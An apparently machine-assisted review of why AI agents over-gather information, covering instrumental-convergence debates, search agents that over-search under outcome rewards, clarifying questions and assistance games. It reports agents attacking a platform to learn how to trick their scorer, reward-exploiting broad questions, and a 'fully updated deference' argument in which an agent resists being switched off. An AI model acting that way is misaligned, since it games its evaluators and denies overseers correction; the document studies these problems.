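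Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely use this calculation to do what curiosity does for people. Even a "maximally curious" AI might not stay curious, because it might replace a drive that sometimes wastes effort on useless puzzles. They do not present this outcome as certain, since language models may end up valuing some forms of investigation for their own sake, much as humans do, and an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop instincts of its own.

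In their example, a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake eventually stops experimenting for good. It controls a billion galaxies, and might use one of them and a million years to try every plausible recipe without repeating any. Once the expected gain from another recipe became infinitesimal, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

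This stopping point can come very late. One galaxy is a billionth of the agent's resources, so the search is worthwhile if it improves the cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. Even if the agent made no mistake, a person who wanted a slice would have to wait a million years.

### Leaving the wait out of the calculation

The agent stops gathering information when more of it no longer serves its own goal. If that goal doesn't include the user's time, the agent ignores that time when deciding when to stop.

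If each check in the table takes five minutes, and each minute of waiting reduces the report's value to the user by 0.001, then each check reduces it by 0.005. The user would want the first two checks, worth 0.09 and 0.009, and then the report. An agent that counts only its electricity, at 0.0001 per check, also makes the third. An agent that counts neither the delay nor the electricity makes the fourth and keeps going.

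For the agent with the electricity bill, the penalty per check is fifty times too small, but the agent makes only one unnecessary check because the value of checking falls so steeply. Research often reduces errors more gradually. Suppose instead that the chance of an error after n checks is 0.1 ÷ n. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent stops after 10 checks. It stops after 32 if the penalty is 0.0001 and after 100 if it is 0.00001. Underestimating the penalty tenfold therefore roughly triples the number of checks. A rough estimate of the harm from waiting may be good enough, and even a poor estimate is much better than assuming zero.

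The user is worse off if the agent's goal extends beyond the user's task. Suppose an assistant wants to answer as many questions as possible over its lifetime, and an hour of experiments would save one second on each of the next million answers. That hour would save about 278 hours in total, so the assistant experiments while the present user waits. Information is worth more when it can improve more later decisions, and the present user's report is only one of a million answers. An agent that could always get a little better at its work might put off the work forever.

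### What the critics dispute

Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that cognitive enhancement would help an agent that had it with the claim that the agent will pursue it. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, yet Gallow isn't likely to try, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on what it requires, its risks and the alternatives.

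To test the second claim, Gallow also imagines an agent with random desires. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, some biases appear. If the desires follow a bell curve, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results it can predict. This counts slightly against self-improvement, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once its mind has changed. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

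Tarsney and Gallow seem to contradict each other about information because they let their agents care about different things. Gallow lets desires cover everything about how a result came about, so an agent may dislike knowing the future or spending time away from its main pursuit. When desires are random, an agent is as likely to dislike such things as to like them. Learning a fact and ignoring it is then a different outcome from never learning it, and may be worth less to the agent, so the second step in the proof of Good's theorem fails. Tarsney's treatment of free information assumes that the agent doesn't mind the learning itself.

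Tarsney's assumption looks closer to the truth for an assistant with a known task, because its goal isn't chosen at random. If the goal covers only the report's accuracy, the assistant has no reason to avoid research, and another search is valuable because it could make the report more accurate. But Gallow's point about costs then matters more, because whether another search is worthwhile depends on whether the goal also covers time.

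One of Gallow's results also helps to explain delay. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking any prize ends the game. With five prizes and random desires, the first prize is the agent's favourite only one time in five, so the agent waits four times in five. Agents with random desires tend to favour choices that leave more choices for later. Research often does that, which makes such agents more likely to choose it, but its results are also hard to predict, which makes them less likely to. Gallow's theorems don't determine which bias is stronger in general.

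Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The definition matters for the paperclip machine because, if anything that raises the probability of success promotes a goal, then the machine's thousandth recount still promotes its goal, just as the first did.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of punishment, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, Bostrom's supporters would have to show that AI systems will seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that their arguments don't show this. Cappelen, Goldstein and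 Hawthorne are sympathetic to this objection. They compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without destroying every rival if they care even modestly about the rivals' people. They consider the exact force of the argument still under investigation.

It takes much less for an agent to neglect its user than to cause a catastrophe. An agent can run another search without wanting power over anyone, and a moral objection to robbery won't stop it. A second goal protects the user only if it gives some weight to the user's time.

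Thorstad thinks language models are likely to understand such unstated limits. Asked by Thorstad whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Similarly, a language model asked for ten paperclips would probably know that its user did not want them counted for ever. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task with a score at the end. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated why OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They found that the most common reason was to learn how the agents' scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it.

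## Search agents that keep searching

A language model with a search tool is an example of an assistant that ignores how long the user waits. Developers usually train it with an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer and so doesn't penalize extra searches. Several research groups have found models trained this way searching for things they already knew and continuing to search after they had enough evidence to answer.

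### How a free search becomes a habit

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, describe a typical form of this training:

1. The model reads a question, writes some reasoning, and then either writes a search query or gives its final answer.
2. If it searches, a program returns the three best-matching passages from Wikipedia, and the model continues reasoning. It can search up to three times.
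3. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.
4. The model makes eight attempts at the same question. The score of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the eight, divided by their standard deviation.
5. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

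Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.5, and each correct attempt scores about +0.94. One correct attempt finds the answer with a single search. Another also finds it on its first search, then runs two more that return the same passages. Both get the same score, so training makes the two useless searches more likely along with the useful one.

Searching increases because some searches help. When the model can't answer from memory, attempts that include a search succeed more often, so training strengthens the habit of searching. Equal credit alone does not explain the increase, because it neither favours nor discourages a useless search. Nothing in the reward counteracts this habit. If all eight attempts are correct, they all score zero, so the model does not learn to prefer the shortest.

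Wang and colleagues add a separate training signal that rewards a search for finding documents that make the reference answer more likely. A search that returns nothing new cannot earn this extra reward, although it still shares in the reward for a correct answer. Compared with training on the correct-answer reward alone, one version of the method raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.8 points in a 7-billion-parameter model.

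### Searching by default

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this habit develop. They distinguish two kinds of over-search. A model over-searches at the question level when it could have answered from memory, and at the step level when it keeps searching after finding enough evidence.

Tang and colleagues trained a model with an outcome reward, and by step 50 of training it almost never answered without searching. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. They do not name the model, so the 50% figure is weaker evidence than their later comparison of three named models.

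Those models were Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The models could search up to five times per question. After training with an outcome reward, all three searched on every test question they could have answered from memory.

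In these tests, a search counts as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with what the search returns. By this definition, 13% to 16% of searches were redundant, but this figure can't be compared with the 50% in the training curve.

Tang and colleagues then added a penalty that depends on what the model currently knows. During training, it attempts each question four times with search switched off and four times with it available:

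- If at least two attempts without search succeed, the question does not need a search. A correct answer then loses 0.05 for every search.
- If no attempt without search succeeds but at least one with search does, a correct answer loses 0.05 only for each search beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt.
- In all other cases, there is no penalty.

For example, if the shortest successful attempt used two searches, another correct attempt with four searches earns a reward of 0.9. Wrong answers receive no search penalty. The penalty starts only after accuracy has stopped improving under the plain outcome reward, so the model can first learn to search well.

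The table compares models trained on outcome reward alone with models trained with the added penalty, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Model | Searches per question | Accuracy | Questions searched despite knowing the answer | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.26 → 1.13 | 46.5% → 45.8% | 100% → 60.6% | 15.6% → 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2% → 48.7% | 100% → 45.9% | 15.4% → 6.3% |
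| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.21 → 1.25 | 53.6% → 52.8% | 100% → 47.5% | 13.3% → 6.1% |

Most of the eliminated searches had contributed little, but some had been useful. On trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its average number of searches from 2.26 to 0.56 with no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%.

### What the user loses

Unnecessary searches take time and money, and they can make answers worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o4-mini. Half of the questions had answers. The rest asked about something nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What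 is the capital of Georgia?"). A good response to these questions is to say that the answer is unknown, correct the false assumption or ask what the user meant.

With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of responses that correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. For most of these models, search therefore improved accuracy much more than it reduced correct refusals.

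The loss depends on what the search returns. People seldom publish a page saying that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. Six models declined to answer at least about 90% of the time when every document gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer.

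Xie and colleagues propose a measure called Tokens Per Correctness to compare token use. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

tokens per correctness = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

Suppose a model responds to 100 questions, and for each it writes 300 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once. Each question then counts as 1,100 tokens. If 60 responses are correct, including correct refusals, that is about 1,830 tokens per correct response.

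On average, adding search doubled this measure from 382 to 765. The true increase in cost is probably larger, because the allowance of 500 tokens per search is too low for the prices Xie and colleagues give for it: $0.60 per million tokens written and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, and the example comes to about 14,900 tokens per correct response.

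They also gradually raised the number of searches o4-mini was allowed. Its overall accuracy was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three, then stayed close to 60% as the limit rose to 19. The tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120. In the main comparison, o4-mini used only about 1,020 tokens per correct response with up to ten searches allowed, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

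The excess was small in absolute terms. Xie and colleagues cut successful search sequences short to find the fewest searches that would still have produced a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, which is about 70% too many but only about a quarter of a search. But a heavier system, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, more than 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

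### When more searching helps

A limit on tool calls that suits trivia questions would be too low for harder research. *DeepDive* (2025) reports that a search model with 32 billion parameters did steadily better on BrowseComp, the test of obscure facts that Anthropic also used, as its limit on tool calls rose. But across repeated attempts, answers that took fewer calls tended to be more accurate. Both results can hold because a higher limit lets the model attempt questions that need long searches, while a long search can also be a sign that the model is failing to find the answer.

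*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that investigate data and decide when to stop. Accuracy gradually improved with more rounds, but the late gains came from a few targeted queries, not exhaustive searching.

A model trained with an outcome reward can also stop searching too soon. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) addressed both stopping too soon and searching too long by inserting messages during training. One message told the model to stop after several searches had brought little of use, and another told it to search once more if recent results had been useful but it was not yet confident in the right answer. They gradually removed the messages so that the model would learn to manage without them. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 41.1% on average, compared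 with 38.0% when trained without the messages. The number of searches rose during training, so better decisions about when to stop did not reduce searching overall.

How much searching is too much depends on the job. Xie and colleagues note that a casual conversation calls for a quick answer, while legal research may need exhaustive coverage.

### Searching a source after judging it useless

A model may search too much because it doesn't notice that the results don't help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by breaking the search tool. Their agents had up to eight actions to answer each HotpotQA question. In one condition, a program replaced everything the agent retrieved with paragraphs from other questions. In other conditions, the tool recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that gave up immediately would miss useful evidence.

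At each step, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, so the agent itself never saw the question. All seven agents labeled the broken tool's results useless in 97% to 100% of recorded judgments, yet most kept using it. After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284. When the experimenters made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

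An agent could stop at a sensible moment only because time was running out, so Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step. An agent that weighs its evidence should be more likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results than after a history that included a useful one. The four open models they tested were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer after the useless run. Part of this gap could be reasonable, since an agent with useful evidence has more reason to answer, but a separate analysis found that additional useless results did not make the smaller models more likely to stop.

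Telling the agents more changed when they stopped, but it mostly failed to make them stop because of the evidence:

- **Permission to answer from memory.** Two of the three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, barely changed. The third, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.
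- **A stated limit.** When the prompt said that they had eight actions and that no answer would count as wrong, the smaller models mostly answered on the last action. With sixteen actions, they waited until the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many calls, without being right more often.
- **A stated price.** A correct answer earned 1 point and each call cost 0.05. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question whatever the evidence, and scored well by doing so.
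- **A stated rule.** The prompt told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. They followed this only partly or not at all.

Enforcing the rule worked better. After five "useless" judgments in a row, the software removed every action except giving an answer. Across all the conditions, success rates rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The basic prompt did not mention a limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have seemed reasonable. The smaller models were right only 15% to 17% of the time when they answered after five useless results, compared with at most 7% when they continued. The experiment counts a lucky guess as a success, but a user might rather hear that the search tool has failed than get a forced answer.

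### Information, price or judgment

Information-seeking does not explain this behaviour well, because an information-seeking agent would leave a source once it expected to learn nothing more from it. Zhang's agents kept querying a source they called useless, and Tang's model kept searching after it had found sufficient evidence. *SearchMaster* (2026) describes search agents that increasingly return to documents they have already seen, which also brings little new information.

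The lack of a penalty for searching explains more of this behavior. When Tang and colleagues added a penalty during training, searches fell by between two-fifths and two-thirds with little loss of accuracy. Zhang's agents responded much less reliably to a penalty stated in the prompt. This fits Turner's view that reward builds habits, since agents see the prompt only after training has formed their habits.

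But unpenalized searches during training may not be the whole cause. Search-R1 was the only one of Zhang's agents trained specifically as a search agent by reinforcement learning. With the broken tool, it searched until its budget ran out on 45% of questions, but on 27% it answered from memory after one or two searches. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without prompting, stopped searching partly in line with the evidence.

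The models' poor estimates of their own knowledge also play a part. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances, Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing and Qwen2.5-7B about answering immediately. But better estimates might not have helped much. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. The models often fail to act on their estimates, and a penalty for searching can't correct that unless training or software connects the penalty to the decision to stop.

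Some reward designs add another cause by rewarding tool use directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward for each tool call, up to 15% at 30 calls. A fully correct answer earns 0.909 after two calls and 1.035 after thirty, before any penalty for repetition. The designers wanted the model to try different queries when the right document was hard to find. They gave the bonus only when the answer earned some reward, but a correct answer still earns more if the model makes more calls to reach it. A requirement to use tools can have a similar effect. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes agents that satisfy such a requirement with repetitive calls whose results don't affect their answers.

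### When searches cost too much

Penalizing every search by a fixed amount, the obvious remedy, can train a model to give up on difficult questions. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 5%. Without searching, the expected reward is 0.02. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the expected reward from searching is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so the model learns not to search. If the penalty applies only when the answer is correct, as in Tang's method, the expected reward from searching is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and searching remains the better choice.

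*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gives a general version of this argument for agents that answer questions about video. If using any tool lowers the reward by more than the improvement in accuracy raises it, answering directly has the higher expected reward. This is especially likely early in training, when a model uses its tools badly and gains little from them.

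When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of ordinary outcome training, and training collapsed at around step 250. When they applied their own method's penalty from the start of training, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%, although it made only slightly fewer searches.

A fixed judgment about which questions need a search can also go out of date. Between steps 100 and 300 of training, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. When Tang and colleagues decided in advance which questions needed a search and never updated that decision, accuracy was 42.8%.

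*SlimSearcher* (2026) proposes another relative measure of efficiency. It rewards efficiency only when an answer is correct, and compares each attempt with the most efficient successful one for the same question. Any such comparison can mislead, because the most efficient success may have been lucky, which would make necessary searches in other attempts look wasteful.

*S1-VL* (2026) reports that a model that reasons about scientific images stopped using tools altogether when its efficiency score was perfect for using none. The designers then changed the score to give nothing for zero calls, full marks for one and less for each further call, and added a separate bonus for using a tool at all. This stopped the model from abandoning tools, but it now gets a higher reward for making one call even when it could answer without any.

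## Assistants that ask questions instead of doing the work

An assistant sometimes needs information that only its user has. If a user asks for a report on "the main suppliers", no search will show whether the user means the largest suppliers or the ones hardest to replace. The assistant can ask, but this demands more of the user than a search does, because the user has to stop other work to read and answer the question. The report may also make no progress in the meantime.

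### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the first reading of the request has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. A report that follows the right reading is worth 10 to the user, and one that follows the wrong reading costs the user 5. If the assistant acts on the likelier reading, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5

If the assistant asks first and gets a clear answer, it can write the right report, worth 10. That is 4.5 more than acting at once is worth, so the assistant should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than 4.5. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, acting at once is worth 9.25, and the limit falls to 0.75.

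Both limits follow from the value of asking. The right report is worth 15 more than the wrong one, so a question is worth 15 times the probability that the assistant's guess is wrong. An assistant should therefore ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm, and less readily when it is more confident in its guess.

If the designers add a learning reward of b for each question, an assistant that maximizes the total will ask whenever the burden on the user is below 4.5 + b in the first case or 0.75 + b in the second. With b at 2, it would ask the second user a question that has a burden of 2.5 and is worth 0.75, leaving the user 1.75 worse off. No single question can leave the user worse off by more than b, but the assistant may ask many. With b at 2, it will ask any question with a burden below 2 even when it has no doubt.

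A learning reward measured in bits shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, but it doesn't depend on how much the answer matters. With the two readings at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, asking which one is right yields 0.88 bits. Suppose the user is also equally likely to prefer blue or grey charts, and the wrong colour lowers the report's value by 0.1. An assistant rewarded for bits would ask about the colour first, because the answer yields a full bit, even though it adds only 0.05 to the report's expected value.

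Asking the right question can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed necessary details from tasks that language models could otherwise complete, then gave the models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Given full instructions and three attempts, GPT-5.2 had succeeded on every task in one set. With one detail missing, its success rate was 44.7% without the tool and 68.4% with it. With two missing, the rates were 40.3% and 77.4%.

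Pu and colleagues write that questions interrupt the user and delay the work, and that too many make the user trust the agent less. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Google's Gemini models asked too few. They measure the improvement in success per question, and leave weighing it against the drawbacks for the user to future work.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the value of a question comes only from what the answer lets the assistant do for the user. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who always receive the same reward. That reward depends on the human's preferences, written θ, which the human knows and the robot does not. At each step:

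1. The human and the robot observe the state of the world.
2. Each of them chooses an action.
3. Both receive the reward that the human's preferences give to the result.
4. The robot updates its beliefs about θ in light of what the human did.

The robot gets no reward for learning itself, but it has a reason to learn because knowing what the human wants helps it earn more of the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a key property of the game that the human is motivated to teach and the robot to learn, although neither has that as an objective. The game also keeps the human's goals distinct from the robot's. A robot that sees someone wanting coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, without wanting coffee for itself.

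One example in the paper shows how the shared reward both encourages and limits teaching. A human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it started out treating all values of θ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the human, when 50 of each would have been worth 50.

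The human does better to make one of each. This loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal will then make 50 of each, for a gain of 3.2. If θ were 0.9, the same signal would mislead the robot, and making two paperclips would teach it everything it needed to know. The human therefore accepts a loss to teach the robot only when the improvement in the robot's work will be larger than that loss.

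The same reasoning would make an assistant ask about the suppliers but not the chart colour, but only if the reward accounts for the user's time. The definition allows this because the reward can depend on the human's actions as well as the robot's, so designers can subtract something each time the human has to answer. They can also discount later rewards, so that waiting lowers the total. If they do neither, asking questions doesn't reduce the reward, and Good's theorem implies that the robot has no reason to stop.

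*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), presented at NeurIPS, compares assistance with reward learning, in which a system first learns what people want and then acts on it. Such a system has to decide what to ask before it knows which answers its work will depend on. In an assistance game, the robot can start with work that doesn't depend on the answer and ask only when a decision requires it. For example, it could collect every supplier's contracts before asking which suppliers the user meant, and might find that both possible meanings cover the same companies, so it doesn't need to ask.

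Most of this work is still theory or small experiments. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used small grid worlds, where the robot might help collect gemstones, with around ten possible goals or fewer. It scaled the method up to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that a human and an assistant play repeatedly, in which the human's preferences may change between rounds. The assistant can have good reason to repeat a question, because an old answer may no longer hold.

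### Fully updated deference

The main dispute about assistance games is whether they would make a powerful AI system safe. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a disagreement between two research organisations. CHAI, which Stuart Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley, favours the approach. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, argues that it won't work.

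Researchers hope that a system unsure of what people want would let them correct it or switch it off. If it saw its programmers trying to switch it off, it would take this as evidence that it had misunderstood them.

Suppose an agent considers two goals equally likely to be the one people want. Acting on a guess is worth 5. If people switch the agent off and do the job themselves, the result is worth 7, because they know the goal but are less capable. With only these two options, the agent lets people switch it off. But it may also be able to stay on, watch people until it knows the goal, and then pursue the goal itself. If it expects that to be worth 9, it has a reason to prevent the switch-off even before it has learned anything. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer to anyone.

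In this argument, learning leads the agent to override its user even though no one rewards learning. As the theory requires, the agent values knowing what people want only because this helps it serve them, and it stays on for that reason.

If the agent is learning what people want, its resistance may do them no harm, since the outcome is better for them. The danger comes from an agent that is mistaken about what it should be learning. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to study people or ask them. But no answer would make it give up the paperclips, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether people want them.

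One reply is that designers should give the agent better initial beliefs. If these include people's true preferences and connect them correctly with what people do, the agent will come to want what people want, and full updating becomes harmless. But this works only if designers get those beliefs right, and they want an off switch in case they get them wrong.

If designers instead made the agent believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people, it would have no reason to stay on and watch, but it would also have no reason to let people take over. It lets them take over only because it thinks their behaviour reflects the true goal, and it can learn from any behaviour that does.

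Changing preferences offer a more limited defence. If people's wishes keep changing, the agent never finishes learning and always has a use for people. But it doesn't have to obey them, and could keep asking what they want while refusing to let them switch it off.

Designers would like an agent that believes its reasoning about its goal may be wrong in a way that more evidence won't correct, and that treats an attempt to switch it off as a sign of such an error. But an agent normally updates on this sign too, and then trusts its new conclusion. Building an agent that doesn't is an open problem.

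Deep learning adds a practical difficulty, because training searches for a network that scores well, and that network isn't guaranteed to track its uncertainty about what the user wants the way an agent in an assistance game does. The objection and the replies concern idealised agents, so they don't establish how any current assistant would behave.

For an ordinary request, the user mostly wants full updating. Once the assistant has learned which suppliers the user meant, it should stop asking and write the report. The objection matters if the user later changes the request and the assistant gives more weight to its own model of the user than to the new instruction.

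### Paying for replies that change the next step

Language models often guess when they should ask, so some researchers reward them for informative questions. Rewarding only the outcome gives little guidance about what to ask. An agent that asks for the right travel dates and then fails to book the flight earns the same reward as one that fails without asking anything. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on groups of five attempts at the same task. On τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks, all five attempts earned the same score in more than three-quarters of groups early in training, so comparing them gave the agent nothing to learn from.

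InfoPO adds a learning reward for each turn of the conversation:

1. The agent asks the user something or uses a tool, and receives a reply.
2. The agent takes its next action, which it writes out as a series of tokens.
3. The training program works out the probability that the model gave to each of those tokens.
4. It replaces the reply with the words "No information found" and works out the probabilities again.
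5. The reward for the first action is the average difference between the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities.

If each token of a booking had a probability of 0.6 with the user's reply and 0.15 without it, the reward would be ln(0.6 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.39. If the reply didn't change the probabilities, the reward would be zero. The method therefore rewards information only if the agent uses it in its next step.

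The program then combines this with the task:

training signal = outcome score + β × gate × information score

The weight β is fixed, but the gate depends on how much the outcomes differ. It is 0.5 when all five attempts earn the same score, and it shrinks as the gap between successes and failures widens and gives the agent more to learn from. Another setting controls how far it shrinks. With three successes scored 1 and two failures scored 0, the gate would fall to about 0.27 under the settings for the UserGym benchmark and almost to zero under those for τ²-Bench.

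With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.410 for the best rival form of reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.481, compared with 0.416. Kong and colleagues also trained the models without the task reward, using only the reward for information. The larger model's average rose slightly, from 0.267 before training to 0.312, and the smaller model's fell slightly, from 0.326 to 0.319.

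An agent might exploit such a reward by asking broad questions, such as "Could you tell me more?" The long replies can change its next step without supplying what the task needs. To test for this, Kong and colleagues compared broad questions with targeted ones, such as a request for an order number, in the 10% of turns that earned the most learning reward, with and without the gate.

| | With gate | Without gate |
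|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-earning turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions among the highest-earning turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average learning reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average learning reward for a broad question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, broad questions earned more reward than targeted ones, and conversations were about 30% longer. The agent still had its task reward, so the problem was how much weight learning kept once the task could guide the agent. Performance also depended on the fixed weight β. It was steady with β between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell sharply at 2, where the agent sought too much feedback. This is the same error as in the supplier example, where a larger b leads to questions that aren't worth asking.

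Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of information to succeed. For example, if a user has one of eight equally likely intentions, an agent that identifies the right one 95% of the time must gain at least 2.6 bits. The theorem doesn't justify gathering more information than the task needs.

On two benchmarks, the agents' conversations lengthened early in training and then levelled off or shortened, and the learning reward became concentrated in the first few turns. On τ²-Bench, where the untrained model's conversations were already too long, they shortened from the start. However, another language model simulated the users, and the learning reward includes no penalty for taking up a user's time. The reward also measures only whether a reply changed the agent's next step, so a misleading reply could produce as much reward as a helpful one.

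### Scoring a question against the right answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this last weakness with CIGAsk, a method that rewards a question only if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely. A frozen predictor, which is a copy of the language model that stays fixed while the agent trains, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The information gain is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 60%, the gain is ln 6, or 1.79. The program limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is 0.54.

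A second reward depends on whether the agent asks at all. People had already labelled each query in the training data as ambiguous or clear. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, but gains nothing extra for answering one directly.

These numbers set a threshold like the one in the supplier example. If the agent thinks a query is ambiguous with probability a, asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average, and not asking earns −0.3a. Asking is therefore better whenever a is above one-third. If the agent also gained 0.3 for answering a clear query directly, the threshold would be one-half. An expected information reward of 0.12 would lower the threshold from one-third to one-fifth, before the training method rescales the two rewards.

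Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, got no new information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

The table shows how each reward affected a 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, with a maximum of 1.

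| Rewards during training | Answer score | Asked when the query was ambiguous | Asked when the query was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| All three, with the agent as its own predictor | 0.607 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

Information gain improved the answers and, on its own, barely changed how often the model asked about clear queries. Adding it to the ambiguity bonus raised that rate from 16.7% to 26.0%. Only about 16% of the dataset's queries are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three-fifths of the queries that the full method asks about would be clear. But the rates depend heavily on the base model. With Gemma-2-9B, the same method asked about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

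In the last row of the table, the agent in training took over scoring its own questions. Its answers became much worse, and its training reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 under the frozen predictor. Li and colleagues attribute this to the scores shifting as the agent changed. But each result comes from a single training run, and InfoPO worked well even though its agent also scored itself, so a frozen predictor may not always be necessary.

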